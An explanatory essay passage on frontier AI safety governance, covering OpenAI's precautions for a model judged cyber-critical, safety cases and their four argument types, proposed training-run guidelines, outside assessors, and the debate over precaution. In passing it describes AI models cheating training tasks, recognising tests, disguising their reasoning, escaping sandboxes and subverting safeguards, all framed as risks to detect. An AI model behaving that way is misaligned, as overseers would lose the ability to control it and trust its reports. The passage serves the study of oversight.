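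These classifications were cautious, but they also let companies release each product on time with extra safeguards instead of waiting for a conclusive study. That can be a sensible choice, as the table shows, but it moves the uncertainty from the model's abilities to the quality of the safeguards, which developers also have to test. Anthropic, for example, expected people to keep finding new ways round its safeguards.

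On 7 August 2026, OpenAI determined that its model GPT-6 Astra might have a Critical level of cyber capability. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) calls the evidence preliminary and says that Astra "may meet" the threshold. OpenAI nevertheless extended its monitoring to every internal use of Astra with tools and kept many tasks involving the model paused until they met stricter security rules. It estimated that monitoring took roughly 20% as much computation as the activity it covered. Partly because of the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release and put its largest planned run on hold.

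OpenAI classed the model as Critical in *Path to Astra* on 1 September, more than three weeks after the precautions were put in place. If OpenAI had waited for a firm finding before taking them, it would have spent those weeks running a model with dangerous abilities under weaker controls.

### Safety cases

A developer can use a threshold to decide when to take more care, but not to judge whether that care is enough. Some researchers want developers to write safety cases for this second purpose. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines these as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used them. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies the idea to decisions about developing a model as well as deploying it, and takes "safe enough" to mean that the system poses no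 unacceptable risk.

A safety case reverses the usual burden of proof, under which a developer can release a model because nobody has shown it to be dangerous. The developer must instead state a claim, break it into smaller claims and give evidence for each. For example, she might argue that a training run cannot damage outside systems because the model has no route to the internet, and that a monitor would stop the run in time if the model found one. A critic can then ask who tested the isolation, how hard they tried to break it, and how many staged escapes the monitor missed.

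Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, sort the possible arguments into four categories:

- **Inability:** the model could not cause a catastrophe even if it tried.
- **Control:** the model might be able to, but outside measures would stop it.
- **Trustworthiness:** the model could cause a catastrophe despite the controls, but it would not.
- **Deference:** AI advisers that have earned people's trust judge the system to be safe.

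The arguments become harder to support further down the list. Capability tests can give good evidence of inability, at least when testers draw out everything a model can do. Arguments from trustworthiness depend on how a model would behave in situations nobody has tried, where evidence is weakest. In these terms, Anthropic could rely on inability for Sonnet 3.7, but needed an argument from control for Opus 4.

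In September 2026 OpenAI proposed guidelines for its own safety cases. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company calls full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and admits it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

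The technical guidelines cover the behaviour that training encourages, the barriers around the model and the monitoring of what it does. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*, developers should:

- check training tasks for ways to cheat, and penalise models that exploit them;
- track how often a model recognises a test, with limits that block further training;
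- hide the model's written reasoning from automatic graders, so that it does not learn to disguise that reasoning;
- attack their own sandboxes (the isolated environments where models run) with partly trained versions of the model;
- monitor runs live, with the power to pause them automatically, and keep records that no one can alter.

Other guidelines concern the people who decide. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Zvi Mowshowitz lists written dissents, a statement of the remaining risks, and approval by the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist. The dissents are "pre-mortems", in which staff imagine that the run has gone wrong and explain why.

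These guidelines covered only reinforcement learning. By November 2026, OpenAI had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use and again before its release, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). It had also signed agreements with four outside assessors. One of them, Apollo Research, is to test four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting safeguards, that models do not subvert them under strong tests, that models have not tried to during internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal any attempt. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but says the terms fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence from its reports, but not merely because a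 finding is unfavourable.

Mowshowitz thinks even the full set of guidelines would not amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system, and he worries about relying on lists. A developer can complete every item on a list without showing that the items together make the system safe.

### The dispute over precaution

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Yoshua Bengio chaired, calls the general problem an "evidence dilemma". AI changes quickly, but evidence about its risks arrives slowly. Governments that act early may commit themselves to measures that don't work, while those that wait for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm.

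Critics of precaution object that ignorance could justify any restriction. Nobody can prove that a large model will never do something terrible, so a rule that demands such proof would ban all of them. In *Laws of Fear* (2005), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued more generally that there are risks on every side, so a strong precautionary principle forbids inaction as well as action. A regulator who blocks a new medicine protects patients from its side effects but leaves them with the disease. In the worked example, a developer who holds back a model with the lower failure rate gives up 0.98 and never learns that it did.

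A common reply is that precaution should depend on severity. The 1992 Rio Declaration limits its precautionary principle to threats of serious or irreversible damage and to cost-effective measures. The arithmetic supports such a limit. If the loss from a failure were 5 instead of 2,000, releasing the model would be worthwhile at any failure rate below 20%. The developer would not need to know whether the rate was 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000, because uncertainty matters only when some plausible answer would change the decision.

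The second condition is that whoever imposes a restriction should say what evidence would persuade them to lift it. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) sets out an approach that comes close to this. A company or regulator commits in advance to require certain protections if a model has a certain capability, and to delay the model if those protections are not ready. For example, if a model can talk a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, consumers must have no easy way to get that help from it. People can accept such a rule without agreeing on whether the danger is close. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counted twelve company policies that tie safeguards to dangerous capabilities.

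The promise to lift a restriction is often vague. Anthropic said it "may" relax the protections on Opus 4, which is better than silence but commits it to nothing. A promise can also depend on a condition that no one could meet, such as a test showing fewer than one failure in a billion uses.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares work, attacks the same policies from the other side. MIRI's *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* argues that any list of dangers and warning signs will be incomplete, perhaps fatally, because an advanced system may do things nobody could have expected. MIRI wants developers to estimate the total risk of an approach and stop if it exceeds the benefits. Suppose our developer has confirmed the lower failure rate for every danger on her list, but there is a 1% chance of an unlisted flaw that makes a release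 fail one time in ten. The release is then worth

0.99 × 0.98 + 0.01 × (1 − 200) = −1.02

The unlisted flaw adds more risk than everything she measured. But nobody knows how to measure a number like the 1%, and a critic could invent one to stop any project. MIRI is right that a list can't bound the total risk, but its alternative needs some constraint on the estimates, or Sunstein's objection applies to it.

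OpenAI has traditionally learned about dangers missing from the list through iterative deployment, which means releasing models in stages and correcting what goes wrong. It says its experience with the long-running model reinforced the value of this approach. David Robinson, who oversaw the safety reports for 12 of OpenAI's launches, disagreed when he resigned in October 2026. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’*, he wrote that the approach "guarantees periodic failures" and that the time for trial and error was over. He wanted AI companies to work more like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with enough layers of protection that one person's mistake cannot cause a disaster.

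Which position is reasonable depends on the size of the possible failure. OpenAI could pause its long-running model, study the failures and try again, so it learned something useful with little harm. In the worked example, a developer who learned by releasing the model might discover the higher failure rate only after a loss of 2,000.
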